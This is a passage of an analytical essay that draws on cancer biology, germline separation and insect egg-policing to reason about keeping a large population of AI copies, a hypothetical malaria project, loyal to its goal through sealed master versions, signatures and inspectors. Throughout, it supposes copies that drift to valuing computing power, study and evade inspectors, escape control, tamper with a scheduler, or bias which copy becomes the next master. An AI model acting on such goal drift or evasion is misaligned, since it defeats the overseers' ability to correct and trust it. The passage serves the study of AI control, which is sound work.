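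Within a species, larger individuals tend to get more cancer. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, notes that taller people get more cancer than shorter ones. Cancer also kills a larger share of dogs in heavier breeds, according to *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*. One possible reason is that breeders made dogs larger faster than natural selection could improve their defences. A digital population could grow a thousandfold in a few days, so unless it strengthened its defences before expanding, it would outgrow them, as large dog breeds may have done.

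### Mutants in healthy tissue

Bodies can have low rates of cancer without preventing selection among their cells. *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (Martincorena, 2019) reports that by middle age about a quarter of the cells in sun-exposed skin carry a mutation in a cancer gene that has helped them spread. In the oesophagus, which sunlight doesn't reach, clones with such mutations come to cover most of the surface. They occupy less than 10% of it in people in their twenties and up to 80% in those over 60, according to *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*.

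Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, tested cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers. In older people, 10% to 20% of cheek cells carried mutations that selection had favoured. Nearly all the clones were tiny, and about 90% of the mutations each appeared in less than 0.1% of the DNA sampled.

Most of these clones never become tumours, partly because a cancer usually needs several mutations in the same cell. Larger clones are more likely to acquire the next mutation. If it has a one in a million chance of occurring in any given cell, a clone of 1,000 cells has about a 0.1% chance of acquiring it, while a clone of a million has a 63% chance. Keeping clones small therefore prevents many cancers, even if all the mutant cells remain in the body.

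Some mutations also help cells spread without making cancer more likely. In the mouths of people aged 65 to 85, Lawson and colleagues found mutations in the gene NOTCH1 in about 10% of cells, compared with 16% of head and neck cancers. For TP53, the figures were 3% of cells and 69% of cancers. This suggests that NOTCH1 mutations are fairly harmless, and they may even be protective. According to the full title of *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, they "impair tumor growth". *Cell competition* describes an experiment in which mutant cells replaced every normal cell in the lining of the mouse oesophagus. A year or more after the experiment began, the mice were healthy and had no tumours there.

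Martincorena suggests that doctors might one day help benign clones crowd out dangerous ones. The malaria project could likewise tolerate harmless variants, such as minds with unusual working habits, and concentrate its inspections on the rest. A body can accept an oesophagus made entirely of mutant cells if it still works, but the project also needs its minds to keep their shared goal. If every mind came to value computing power above fighting malaria but kept doing its old job, the project would have lost that goal even though it would still work for a while.

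### Cancers that outlived their hosts

A few cancers have outlived the animals in which they began. Tasmanian devils, which are meat-eating marsupials, spread facial tumours when they bite each other. Living cancer cells move from one animal to the next and continue to divide. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* traces one of these cancers to about 1986 and another to about 2011. The older lineage has therefore existed for some 40 years, while a devil in the wild usually lives for five or six. Both cancers are still evolving, and one branch of the older lineage has lost part of its DNA repair system, so it mutates unusually fast. *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* warned that the disease threatened the species with extinction.

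A similar cancer in dogs, which spreads through sex, began in an ancient breed, according to *Open questions*. It now infects dogs in at least 90 countries. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* reports that its cells have repeatedly taken new mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, from the dogs they infect. The cancer's own mitochondria may accumulate too many harmful mutations to last indefinitely. A rogue digital lineage wouldn't have this weakness, because it could copy its files exactly.

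Several kinds of shellfish catch cancer from cells in seawater, and in one case the cells come from a different species. Transmission between people is extremely rare. *The devil is in the details* (Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues, 2018) mentions only a few cases in organ recipients with suppressed immune systems and a small number in which a mother's cancer spread to her fetus.

### What carries over to digital minds

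The malaria project resembles a body in the ways that make cancer possible. It contains very many copies, and a variant can gain by breaking rules that benefit the whole. The project would also depend on some of its members to restrain others. Such a population can contain many successful cheaters and still function for decades, as bodies do.

Stored minds have an advantage over cells because they can be copied exactly. Lawson and colleagues estimate that a cheek cell gains about 23 single-letter mutations a year, whereas a stored mind need not change at all. But a running mind that learns may change much more in a year than a cheek cell does.

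The project could also redesign its defences quickly. Elephants acquired most of their extra TP53 copies over about 40 million years, while engineers might distribute a new safeguard in an afternoon. However, a disloyal mind might be able to study its inspectors and plan a way around them, which a cancer cell can't do with the immune system. Natural selection has also tested the body's defences in enormous numbers of animals, and those with poor defences left fewer young. A single digital civilization would have no such history of failures to learn from. It could run trials on test populations, but small or short ones would probably miss the rarest failures.

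Most cancers die with their host, so the next cancer has to evolve the same abilities again. The body's defences pass from parents to children and can improve over many generations. The greatest difference with digital minds is that an escaped lineage might outlive the project. It could keep everything it had learned about avoiding detection, as the devil tumours keep their adaptations for spreading, and wait for another chance.

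Bodies therefore give some reason for optimism, because they can suppress cheating among trillions of cells for a lifetime. The defences still use energy and compete with other needs, as Dujon and colleagues note, and cancer kills many people. They have also only had to last a lifetime, because each child starts again from one cell, leaving behind nearly all the mutant clones in its parents' bodies. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, describe this single-cell start, along with the separation of the germline from other cells, as a standard explanation for cooperation within bodies, though they point out that many organisms thrive with neither. A malaria project that ran for thousands of years without a fresh start would have to suppress cheating for far longer than even elephants, with their many copies of TP53, have had to.

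## Allowing only protected master versions to be copied

The malaria project could restart its minds from one stored mind as often as it liked. It would make every new copy from the stored mind and never copy a mind that had been at work. The stored mind is a master version if the working copies cannot change it. Animals reproduce in a similar way, and social insects enforce a similar arrangement on each other.

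### Changes that die with the body

In the late nineteenth century, the biologist August Weismann argued that an animal's germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, is distinct from the rest of its body. *Closing the circle of germline and stem cells* explains that, in his theory, hereditary information can pass from the germline to the body but not back. If a skin cell mutates, its descendants in the skin inherit the mutation, but the animal's young don't.

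Many animals set their germline aside while they are still embryos. In *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), the biologist Leo Buss argued that this early separation limits conflict among cells. A skin cell that outgrows its neighbours still can't become an egg, so its advantage ends when the animal dies.

Early separation can't be essential, because plants, flatworms and corals make eggs or sperm from the same stem cells that build their adult tissues. The usual explanation for plants is that rigid cell walls stop rogue cells from travelling. Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016) object to theories like Buss's in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*. Most animals grow from a single cell, so a selfish mutation in an egg ends up in every cell of the offspring. The mutation then loses its advantage because there are no unselfish cells left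 to exploit.

A body made entirely of rogue cells would probably die before it reproduced, but the malaria project could survive a similar takeover. If a mind that valued computing power above all else became the master version, every copy would share that value, and the project could prosper for centuries without treating any patients.

Early separation also reduces how many times cells copy their DNA between generations. The cells that become a woman's eggs stop dividing early in her development. Sperm come from cells that keep dividing, about 30 times by puberty and 400 by age 30, and sperm carry many new mutations to the offspring.

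Radzvilavicius and colleagues modelled this trade-off for mutations in mitochondria. In their model, early germlines spread through the population when copying errors were common. When errors were rare, animals did better if they made eggs late, after more cell divisions. Each division splits the damaged mitochondria unevenly, so some eggs end up with hardly any, and selection can then favour the offspring from those eggs.

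The reason to seal the master is that selection among working minds cannot be trusted, because it favours whatever gets them copied. That reason would remain even if copying were perfect, so the rarity of digital copying errors does not turn the model into an argument against sealing. In the model, selection favours healthy mitochondria, which the animal needs.

### Workers that stop each other from breeding

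In most species of ants, bees and wasps, workers can't mate, but many can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers often eat these eggs or attack the workers that lay them. A honeybee colony may contain 50,000 females that can lay, yet the queen is the mother of all the females and 99.9% of the males, according to Ratnieks and Helanterä in *The evolution of extreme altruism and inequality in insect societies*.

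Biologists first explained this policing by relatedness. They expected workers to destroy each other's eggs where the queen's sons are their closer relatives. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) tested the idea on 50 species. In 43 of them, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so relatedness gave them no reason to police each other. Workers still produced less than 10% of the males in 30 of those 43. Hammond and Keller concluded that harm to the colony matters a great deal, since workers that breed spend less time finding food and raising young.

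That result is relevant to copies, which are all equally related to each other. Policing can still be worthwhile among them if unauthorised copying harms the group. Workers of the ant *Platythyrea punctata*, whose colonies are clones, attack nestmates that start to reproduce. Effective policing also reduces selfishness, because when other workers eat almost every egg that a worker lays, selection favours workers that don't waste effort on laying.

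Colonies without this division of labour are more exposed to cheaters. *Cancer*, a review that compares tumours with ecosystems, describes a Japanese ant in which every female both works and reproduces. A lineage has appeared that lays more eggs and does little of the work.

Policing can also fail against a lineage from outside the colony. Workers of the Cape honeybee can produce daughters without mating. Since 1990 the descendants of a single worker have been invading colonies of a neighbouring subspecies in South Africa, over an area of about 275,000 square kilometres. An invaded colony loses its queen and eventually dies, and the parasites destroy thousands of colonies a year.

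The host colonies resist the parasites. Neumann and Pirk (2019), in *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, put young parasites into four colonies, removed the survivors after ten days and introduced new ones 36 hours later. The parasites' average daily death rate rose from 19.7% in the first round to 39.4% in the second. For harmless workers of the hosts' own subspecies, it rose only from 13.8% to 21.3%. The colonies seem to have learned from the first invasion. Digital inspectors restarted from a master every morning couldn't learn this way, so the project would have to keep a record of past intruders for them to read.

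### A sealed master and its working copies

The malaria project could adapt both arrangements by adopting five rules.

1. No working copy can change the master.
2. No working copy can make copies, of itself or of anything else. A separate service starts every mind from the master.
3. Each working copy runs for a limited time, and then the service deletes it.
4. Working copies hand in results, such as trial data and drug designs, but the project never installs any part of their altered minds in a new copy.
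5. A new master needs approval from people or minds that don't gain from the choice.

The first two rules remove heredity among the workers. In Price equation terms, every worker leaves zero copies, so none can leave more than another.

The third rule is necessary because a variant can also become common by lasting longer. Suppose 1% of new minds lose the malaria goal on their first day and stay for 30 days, while the loyal ones leave after one day. About 23% of the minds at work will then be disloyal, even though no disloyal mind has been copied. If every mind leaves on time, the figure is at most 1%. Shulman's short-lived copies follow the same rule.

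The fourth rule lets the project keep a vaccine without keeping the mind that designed it. The fifth rule is the hardest to get right because every copy inherits whatever the approvers accept.

### Copying errors and learned changes

Suppose a stored mind takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and storage or copying corrupts one bit in 10¹⁵. Each copy then has 0.008 errors on average, so about one copy in 125 is faulty.

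A checksum, a short number that a program calculates from the whole file, can catch these faults because changing the file almost always changes the number. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly corrupted file produces the right number with a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. If the project made a billion copies a day for a million years, the expected number of corrupted copies that passed the check would be below 10⁻⁵⁹. When a copy fails, the project makes another.

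A checksum protects only against accidents, because someone who alters a file on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. The project could guard against this by adding a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. Both methods can confirm that a file is the one the approvers accepted, but not that they were right to accept it.

A checksum also doesn't detect changes that come from what a mind learns. If each mind works for a day and then serves as the original for the next one, every file in the chain can be a perfect copy of a mind that has changed. The table compares a chain of 1,000 of these steps with 1,000 copies made directly from the master. It assumes that each working life has a 0.1% chance of replacing the malaria goal with another and always shifts the mind's other priorities by one unit.

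| | Last mind in a chain of 1,000 | Any one of 1,000 copies from the master |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected copying errors, without checksums | 8 | 0.008 |
| Chance of having lost the malaria goal after its working life | 63% | 0.1% |
| Typical shift in priorities, if shifts are random | About 32 units | 1 unit |
| Shift in priorities, if the work always pushes the same way | 1,000 units | 1 unit |

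Checksums would bring the first row close to zero in both columns and leave the other rows unchanged. About one of the 1,000 copies made from the master would still lose the goal, but no later copy would inherit the loss.

A project that sometimes updates its master falls between the two columns. If it replaces the master with a randomly chosen working copy every 50 rounds, 1,000 rounds add only 20 working lives to the line of descent, and the chance of losing the goal along that line is about 2%.

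### Proposals to control copying

In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) made a detailed proposal of this kind for physical robots that evolve. Each robot would have a digital specification sheet that serves as its DNA. A computer would alter one robot's sheet or combine the sheets of two, and machines would build the offspring from 3D-printed parts, batteries, sensors and motors.

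Eiben and colleagues would allow robots to reproduce only in one or a few centres. Staff could limit how many robots they make each day, check each new specification before building from it, and test the finished robot before release. They could also stop evolution by shutting down the centres. Designers might build the robots without a wish to reproduce on their own, but evolution could produce one, so staff would have to check that each new robot still had the intended values.

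These centres would control reproduction without stopping evolution, since their purpose is to breed better robots. Allowing only a master version to be copied is stricter, because every copy starts out the same. But robots are easier to control in one respect, because building one takes parts and a workshop, whereas copying a digital mind takes only a computer with enough capacity. Hanson's example of the businessman with 10,000 hidden copies shows how much inspection it could take to control copying.

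*Evolvable AI*, by Müller and colleagues, also proposes restricting copying. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, proposes to "gate replication" and to treat variants of AI models as genetic material. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a person would have to approve any deployment, including one in which an AI system runs itself on another computer. Reviewers would check the origins of merged models and of adapters, which are small add-on files that alter a model. The proposals also include licences, staged releases, audits and routine tests for deception.

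It is reasonable to call an adapter genetic material, because it can change the behaviour of every copy that uses it. A rule that barred changes to the main model but let anyone attach an adapter would protect only part of what copies inherit.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the scientists want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". They warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

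The risk that selection will make minds better at escaping is a strong argument against letting working copies reproduce under supervision, but it has less force against a sealed master. Bacteria that survive a weak dose of antibiotic multiply, so the population is harder to kill with the next dose. A working mind that nearly escapes leaves no copies, so the next day's minds are no better at escaping. If one working life in a billion ends in an escape, and a million copies work each day, an escape would happen about once every 1,000 days on average. Selection won't raise that rate as long as the master stays the same, but even one escape may be too many.

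The risk assessment that Rana and Singh propose would ask whether a system could become a lineage. It looks for five things:

- the ability to start new instances without human help
- changes that persist and pass on, for example in prompts, memories or code
- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging
- selection by rewards, markets, user engagement or survival
- access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots and the like

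In a system called Continual Harness, an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run and can also update its underlying model, without resetting its environment. A sealed master is almost the opposite. But the malaria project could still fail parts of the assessment, because its minds would vary during their working lives, the best performers would earn rewards, and shared notes could pass on changes that aren't in the master.

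Rana and Singh recommend lineage records, and would also require developers to sign each variant of an agent and be able to revoke it. In the malaria project, computers would run only minds with a valid signature. If inspectors found a fault in the current master, they could revoke its signature and stop every copy that depended on it. The project would then need an older, trusted master to restart from, or its work would end. Revoking a signature has no effect on a computer that doesn't check signatures, so the project would still need to control who holds the files.

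### Choosing the next master

The project will fall behind on new medicine if it never updates the master, so someone has to decide which changes to accept. Regulators already face a smaller version of this problem with medical AI that keeps learning after approval. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* describes how they must decide which kinds of change to permit, anticipate, monitor or constrain. The United States, the European Union and South Korea have taken different approaches.

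If copies do the approving, a disloyal approver may favour minds like itself, as in the council of 100. Human approvers can be biased too. Eiben and colleagues warn that robots might evolve big eyes or pleasant sounds because people grow fond of robots that have them and let them reproduce. Fondness might also make people reluctant to switch a robot off. A malaria mind that is good company could gain the same advantage. As a precaution, approvers could judge candidates from anonymous records and never meet them.

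Performance can bias the choice more than charm does. Suppose that when an update is due, 1,000 of the million working copies have come to value computing power above fighting malaria. If the project promotes a copy at random, it has a 0.1% chance of choosing one of them. But it will probably want the copy with the best results. If the rival goal makes a mind 100 times as likely to be that copy, the chance rises to about 9%. Over 20 such updates, if the approvers notice nothing, the project has about an 85% chance of promoting a disloyal mind at least once, compared with 2% under random promotion.

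The project would do better to train a fresh copy of the old master than to promote any worker. It could teach the copy the new medicine from approved material, test it and seal the result. Approvers should compare each candidate with the first master as well as the latest. If they only require each candidate to match its predecessor's answers on 99% of their questions about goals, the twentieth update could differ from the original on as many as 20% of those questions.

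Keeping several masters would let the project compare different approaches, but it could also restart selection. For example, ten masters might begin with equal shares of the hardware, one of them with a rival goal. If that master's copies work slightly faster and so gain 1% more hardware relative to the others at every reallocation, they will have half of all the hardware after about 221 reallocations. That takes seven months if reallocation is daily and more than two centuries if it is yearly. Giving each master a fixed share would prevent this, but sealing the ten files makes no difference to it.

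### Lessons that arrive through reports

Teaching a fresh copy from approved material avoids copying the workers' minds into the new master, but the workers probably wrote much of that material. Their reports can pass on habits and values as well as findings, like the notes and training data in the experiments on inherited differences.

Biologists are also investigating possible leaks in Weismann's barrier. *Environmentally Induced Epigenetic Transgenerational Inheritance and the Weismann Barrier* discusses evidence that an animal's surroundings can alter what its germ cells pass on without altering the DNA sequence. In the malaria project, the reports would be a much larger leak, because the project would use them to change the master on purpose.

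If the project trains the next master on everything the workers write, workers that write more would have more influence on it, even though none of them could make copies. If 1% of the workers write 20 times as much as each of the others, they produce about 17% of the text, and their way of seeing things could become more common. A limit on how much text each worker contributes would remove that advantage.

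The project could also restrict what kind of material gets through. A table of infection rates that other teams have checked can carry less of its writer's values than an essay on how to run a campaign. Shulman similarly suggested that members of joint inspection teams, which enforce treaties between groups of digital minds, send only short, public messages, which would make codes harder to use. The record of past intruders that new inspectors read each morning would need to be restricted in the same way, since it would shape every inspector's judgement at once.

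Records of where each piece of training material came from would allow a further test. The project could train two candidates from the same master, one with a particular team's reports and one without, and offer both computing power that wouldn't help end malaria. If only the candidate trained with the reports accepted, and did so in repeated trials, the reports would be the likely cause.

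## One distributed mind or many separate copies

The malaria project needs masters, inspectors and rules about reports because it consists of many minds that learn separately. It might avoid needing them by running a single superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any person, across all its machines, since there would then be no copies to disagree with each other.

Whether a million machines run one mind or many depends on what they share and how often. The parts of a joined mind continuously share memories, learning and decisions. Separate copies have only their origin in common, and each learns and decides alone from the moment it starts. Hanson observes that values are more uniform within a brain than within a nation, which suggests that a joined mind would keep its goal better than separate copies would. The comparison may not hold for a mind whose parts are far apart or out of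 contact for as long as a month, because a brain is small and its parts are always in contact.

### Where today's systems fall

Current AI systems fall between these designs. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which part of such a system could count as a mind. A company may process successive messages of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip serves many conversations at once. Within a conversation there are many connections, because the model stores information about each token it reads and uses it to produce the next token. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, has 64,000 such connections after 100 tokens.

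Two separate conversations have no links of this kind. They share only the model's parameters, unless the operators add a common memory. Identical parameters don't guarantee a common goal. *The Pando Problem* points out that the same model could play a helpful assistant called Claude and a sneaky one called Fraud. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem were somewhat closer to a single mind, since they exchanged findings as they went.

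### Joining minds

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) considered linking brains or uploads until each could consciously recall whatever the others knew. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Cutting these fibres produces two minds with separate knowledge and preferences, so connecting two brains should join two minds into one. A direct connection would probably leave only one stream of attention. Sotala and Valpola preferred a design in which several streams of attention share one memory, so the mind could do many things at once.

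If an economist's mind were joined to a physicist's, the combined mind could notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Joining also helps minds pursue a shared goal, because members of a group often duplicate each other's work or leave it to someone else. For example, a joined mind working against malaria wouldn't send medicine to the same village twice by mistake.

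But minds can join and still have conflicting goals. In one of Sotala and Valpola's examples, two minds join to promote communism and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. The combined mind could also develop preferences that neither had before, or an enemy could build a flawed mind for it to absorb. Copies of a mind working on malaria would have less of this trouble if they joined immediately than if they had lived apart for years.

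Sotala and Valpola thought selection might itself produce joined minds. If joining makes minds more productive, those that don't care about keeping a separate identity will earn more and can afford more copies. In the extreme case, joined minds would trade almost all their memories and differ only in their final goals. It might then make more sense to think of the goals as competing with each other, with the minds merely carrying them.

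### Merging what separate copies have learned

Copies that learn separately can still combine their lessons. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the training of one model among eight groups of chips. Each group trained its own copy on different data, while a central program combined the changes by a form of averaging and sent back the result. The program updated one of the model's 24 pieces at each step, returning to each piece every 24 steps. The models did about as well on tests as models trained in lockstep. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a looser method that keeps disagreement between copies low but doesn't eliminate it.

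Averaging parameters works against selection because it removes differences between copies. Suppose one of 1,000 copies comes to value computing power, and this changes some of its parameters. An equal average keeps only a thousandth of that change, though the effect on behaviour may not shrink in proportion. Averaging also shrinks the changes from a useful discovery that only one copy made. If bargaining shifts all 1,000 copies in the same direction, the average keeps the whole shift.

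The average may also be weighted unequally. Douillard and colleagues give more weight to groups that have processed more data, so a group that works twice as fast counts about twice as much. In the malaria project, selection would then act through the averaging, because the fastest workers would influence the common mind most, much as prolific report writers could influence the next master.

Merging models that have specialised is riskier. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) combined a mathematics model and a programming model that came from the same original model. The two had scored 84.4% and 81.8% on a test of school mathematics, but the model made by simply averaging them scored 22.0%. Seven of the study's 22 merges produced a model much worse than the original.

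Lee and colleagues calculate what averaging removes from each parameter. If x is the change that a model has made to it, the loss is

mean of x² − (mean of x)²,

which is the variance of the changes. If one model raised a parameter by 3 and the other lowered it by 3, the average change is 0 and the variance is 9, so both lessons disappear. If both raised it by 3, the variance is zero and nothing is lost. For one pair of models, a warning score based on this variance grew roughly with the square root of the amount of separate training, so four times as much training would double it.

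Lee and colleagues also devised a repair that discards small average changes, which are likely to be noise. It brought the merged model back to 81.4% on school mathematics. On harder problems, however, it scored 30.2%, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist, so the merged model still lacked much of the specialist's ability.

In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) merged up to nine specialist models at a time. They found that most of the gain came from the first five or six, and that larger models were easier to merge.

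A project could instead leave the models unchanged and pool their memories. In *CoMem*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six existing memory designs in four kinds of agent team. On planning tasks, 19 of the 24 combinations did worse than the same team without memory. Yu and colleagues attribute this to untested lessons crowding the shared store and to agents with different roles becoming alike. In their own system, each agent keeps its notes private until they have proved useful. All four teams did better with this system than without memory. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) similarly reports better results when agents consolidate their experience before sharing it.

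The malaria project might welcome agents becoming alike if it cared only about unity. But it also needs negotiators and chemists.

### How distance divides a mind

A joined mind also depends on fast signals. Light travels through optical cable at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message to the far side of the Earth takes a tenth of a second. This delay matters more to a mind that thinks quickly. The last column of this table shows how long a round trip would feel to a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a person.

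| Destination | One-way delay | Round trip, as the fast mind experiences it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far side of the Earth | 0.1 seconds | About 3 minutes |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 4 days to a month |
| Nearest star | 4.25 years | 8,500 years |

On Earth, this mind could still share its memories, but it would be very slow if every part waited for all the others before each decision. A part on Mars would have to make most decisions alone.

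Each half of a mind split between Earth and Mars would also have to learn alone for longer. In the experiments by Douillard and colleagues, each exchange took two training steps. If a step lasted ten seconds, a signal's round trip to Mars would take between 36 and 270 steps. The two halves could keep training in the meantime, but they would diverge more and become harder to merge.

Outdated lessons can also do harm. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents relied on experience with an earlier version of the systems they were using. They succeeded in 46% of tasks after one outdated example, 33% after three and 26% after ten, while agents with valid experience succeeded in at least 97%. If one half of the mind received a month of old memories from Mars, it might do better to ignore some of them.

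Even supervision becomes impractical around another star. Suppose a rival goal reaches half the minds there in 58 days, as in the earlier example with hourly generations. Earth would hear about it more than four years later, and its reply would take as long again. A colony that far away is a separate copy, even if its founders meant it to be part of one distributed mind. It could still keep the malaria goal by restarting from a sealed master, but not through constant contact with Earth.

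### Selection inside a single mind

If the project stays on Earth and runs one joined mind, selection might still act on that mind's habits, memories and sub-processes, because they compete for attention and computing time.

Neuroscientists have proposed something similar for the brain. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* describes theories in which groups of neurons compete for stimulation and reward, and the successful groups survive. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* objects that this is a single round of selection, whereas evolution needs new variation in every round. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* presents a model in which repeated selection among circuits could greatly speed up learning, but acknowledges that no experiment had shown neurons copying circuits the way the model required. A digital mind wouldn't have this difficulty, since it can copy a memory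 or sub-process at any time.

Some AI memory systems already select among memories. In CoMem, an agent deletes a private note that has gone unused for too long. The system moves a note to the shared store if agents have used it often enough and their average score while using it is at least as good as usual. A useless note could pass this test if it mostly came up in easy tasks. *SF-AMS* (2026) gives each of an agent's memories a "survival potential", which rises when the agent uses the memory and otherwise falls.

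Memories affect which considerations occur to a mind, even though they aren't goals themselves. If a single distributed mind working on malaria spent most of its time bargaining for computing power, it would keep strengthening its memories about computing power and might gradually lose interest in malaria. An inspector looking for a disloyal copy would find none, because the whole mind would have changed together.

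Selection may not require copying. In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) simulated two types of unit, A and B, that never reproduce. The environment produces both at random, and a catastrophe regularly destroys them all. When the environment produced A and B at equal rates but B lasted twice as long, selection through persistence alone made B more common after every catastrophe.

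The main result was that A took over when each A made the environment more likely to produce further As and B had no such effect, even though B still lasted twice as long. The changes to the environment survived the catastrophes that destroyed the units. In a grid of 100 compartments, A started in only one and had almost completely replaced B everywhere after 35 catastrophes. But when B could change its surroundings half as effectively as A, the two ended up about equally common.

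Standard definitions of natural selection require parents and offspring, so some biologists would call this something else. The model also has no mutation, so it can change how common A and B are but can't produce a new adaptation. The result still matters to the malaria project because the catastrophes resemble a nightly restart. Sub-processes that favour computing power might also adjust the scheduler, the program that decides what to run, so that it starts more sub-processes like them. Deleting every sub-process at midnight would leave the altered scheduler in place. Separate copies made from a sealed master could exploit the same weakness, much as Tierra's parasites exploited copying routines outside themselves.

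### When a collective becomes an individual

Biologists have a stricter test of unity than shared memory. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) treats a group as an individual when whole groups meet Lewontin's conditions. Natural selection can then act on whole groups and may override selection among their members.

Rainey describes an experiment with red and green bacteria that differed only in their fluorescent colour. Researchers put an equal mixture into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and used each remaining well to start two new ones. When they chose at random which wells to keep, only green bacteria remained after 35 rounds, because green cells grew faster. When they kept the wells with the most even mixture, both colours survived.

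An operator could run many joined minds in the same way and copy those whose parts still served the malaria goal, but would need a reliable way to test this. Rainey expects continued selection on groups to eventually favour bacteria that maintain the mixture without help.

A joined mind with no rivals and no offspring can't benefit from this process. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey uses the phrase "persistence without descent" for AI systems that developers update but that don't reproduce. If the parts of such a mind drift away from work on malaria, no better-united mind exists to replace it. Its designers would have to build in the restraints that selection among groups might otherwise supply. For example, they could prevent any part from launching copies of itself, just as genes in a chromosome can no longer copy themselves independently.

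### What each design gives up

| | Joined mind | Copies that merge regularly | Copies that share only an origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unity | Shared memories and decisions, but habits can compete | Merging shrinks differences but keeps shared shifts | Differences last until the copy's deletion |
| Speed | Learns each lesson once, but waits for signals | Works between merges, but may lose special skills | Never waits, but repeats lessons others have learned |
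| A single fault | Can affect every part at once | Spreads in diluted form at the next merge | Stays in one copy, unless the original had it |

Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year to estimate how much separation helps with hardware faults. A system that trained in lockstep spent 58% of its time on useful work, even though it could continue without the failed chips, while eight separate groups spent 88%.

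Faults in goals follow a similar pattern. If a joined mind has a 1% chance each year of adopting a rival goal, the project will lose everything once a century on average. With 1,000 separate copies and the same chance for each, about ten will adopt a rival goal in a typical year, and the other 990 can remove them. This advantage disappears if all the copies inherit the same weakness. A joined mind might also be less likely to adopt a rival goal, since each part could see what the others were doing.

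The project could try to combine the advantages of both designs by having the copies constantly share facts while each kept the goal it got from a sealed master. That would work only if knowledge can be separated from preferences. Hanson doubted this, but Sotala and Valpola thought it might be possible for some memories and skills.

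## What it costs to stop evolution

If a mind's knowledge can't be separated from its preferences, a project that resets its minds to protect their goal also loses some of what they have learned. Stopping evolution has other drawbacks. Researchers have measured some in today's AI systems, while others can only be estimated or depend on moral questions.

### One mind for every job

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson explained why a group that runs only brief copies of a single mind might innovate less. Copies adapt differently to different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge all those adaptations. The group would then have to choose the mind with the best average performance, which may be much worse at each job than the best specialist.

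Suppose the malaria project needs equal amounts of chemistry and negotiation. One mind produces 90 units of work a day as a chemist and 30 as a negotiator, another does the reverse, and a third produces 65 at either job. The third has the best average, so a project with one master would use it. A project that used both specialists would get 38% more work from the same number of copies. Merging the specialists might not help much, because even the repaired model in Lee and colleagues' experiments did far worse on hard problems than the mathematics specialist.

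The project could seal two master copies, a chemist and a negotiator, but it would then have to check the goals of both. Sealed specialists also don't improve, so they may fall behind as malaria parasites evolve resistance to drugs. Gao and colleagues call the static nature of language models a "critical bottleneck" in open-ended settings for a similar reason.

### Weaknesses that every copy shares

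Identical minds could fail together, much as US corn did in 1970, when a fungus destroyed about 15% of the crop. Most of the country's corn carried the same inherited trait, which made seed cheaper to produce but left the plants vulnerable to one strain of the fungus.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much a crowd of forecasters loses when its members are alike. Copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. If the correlation between two copies' errors is ρ, then N copies are worth about

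N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4. More copies hardly help, because the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were no more accurate than one copy working alone. If the members of the malaria project's council made equally similar errors, 100 of them would also be worth about 1.4 independent judges.

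Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, raised their worth to about 2, and mixing two different models raised it to about 2.2. Part of the correlation came from training models to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Training that makes copies more dependable may therefore also make them fail together. The models were fairly small, though, and the questions focused on common misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the effect.

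Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. A malaria mind that inspects its fellow copies could approve their mistakes for the same reason.

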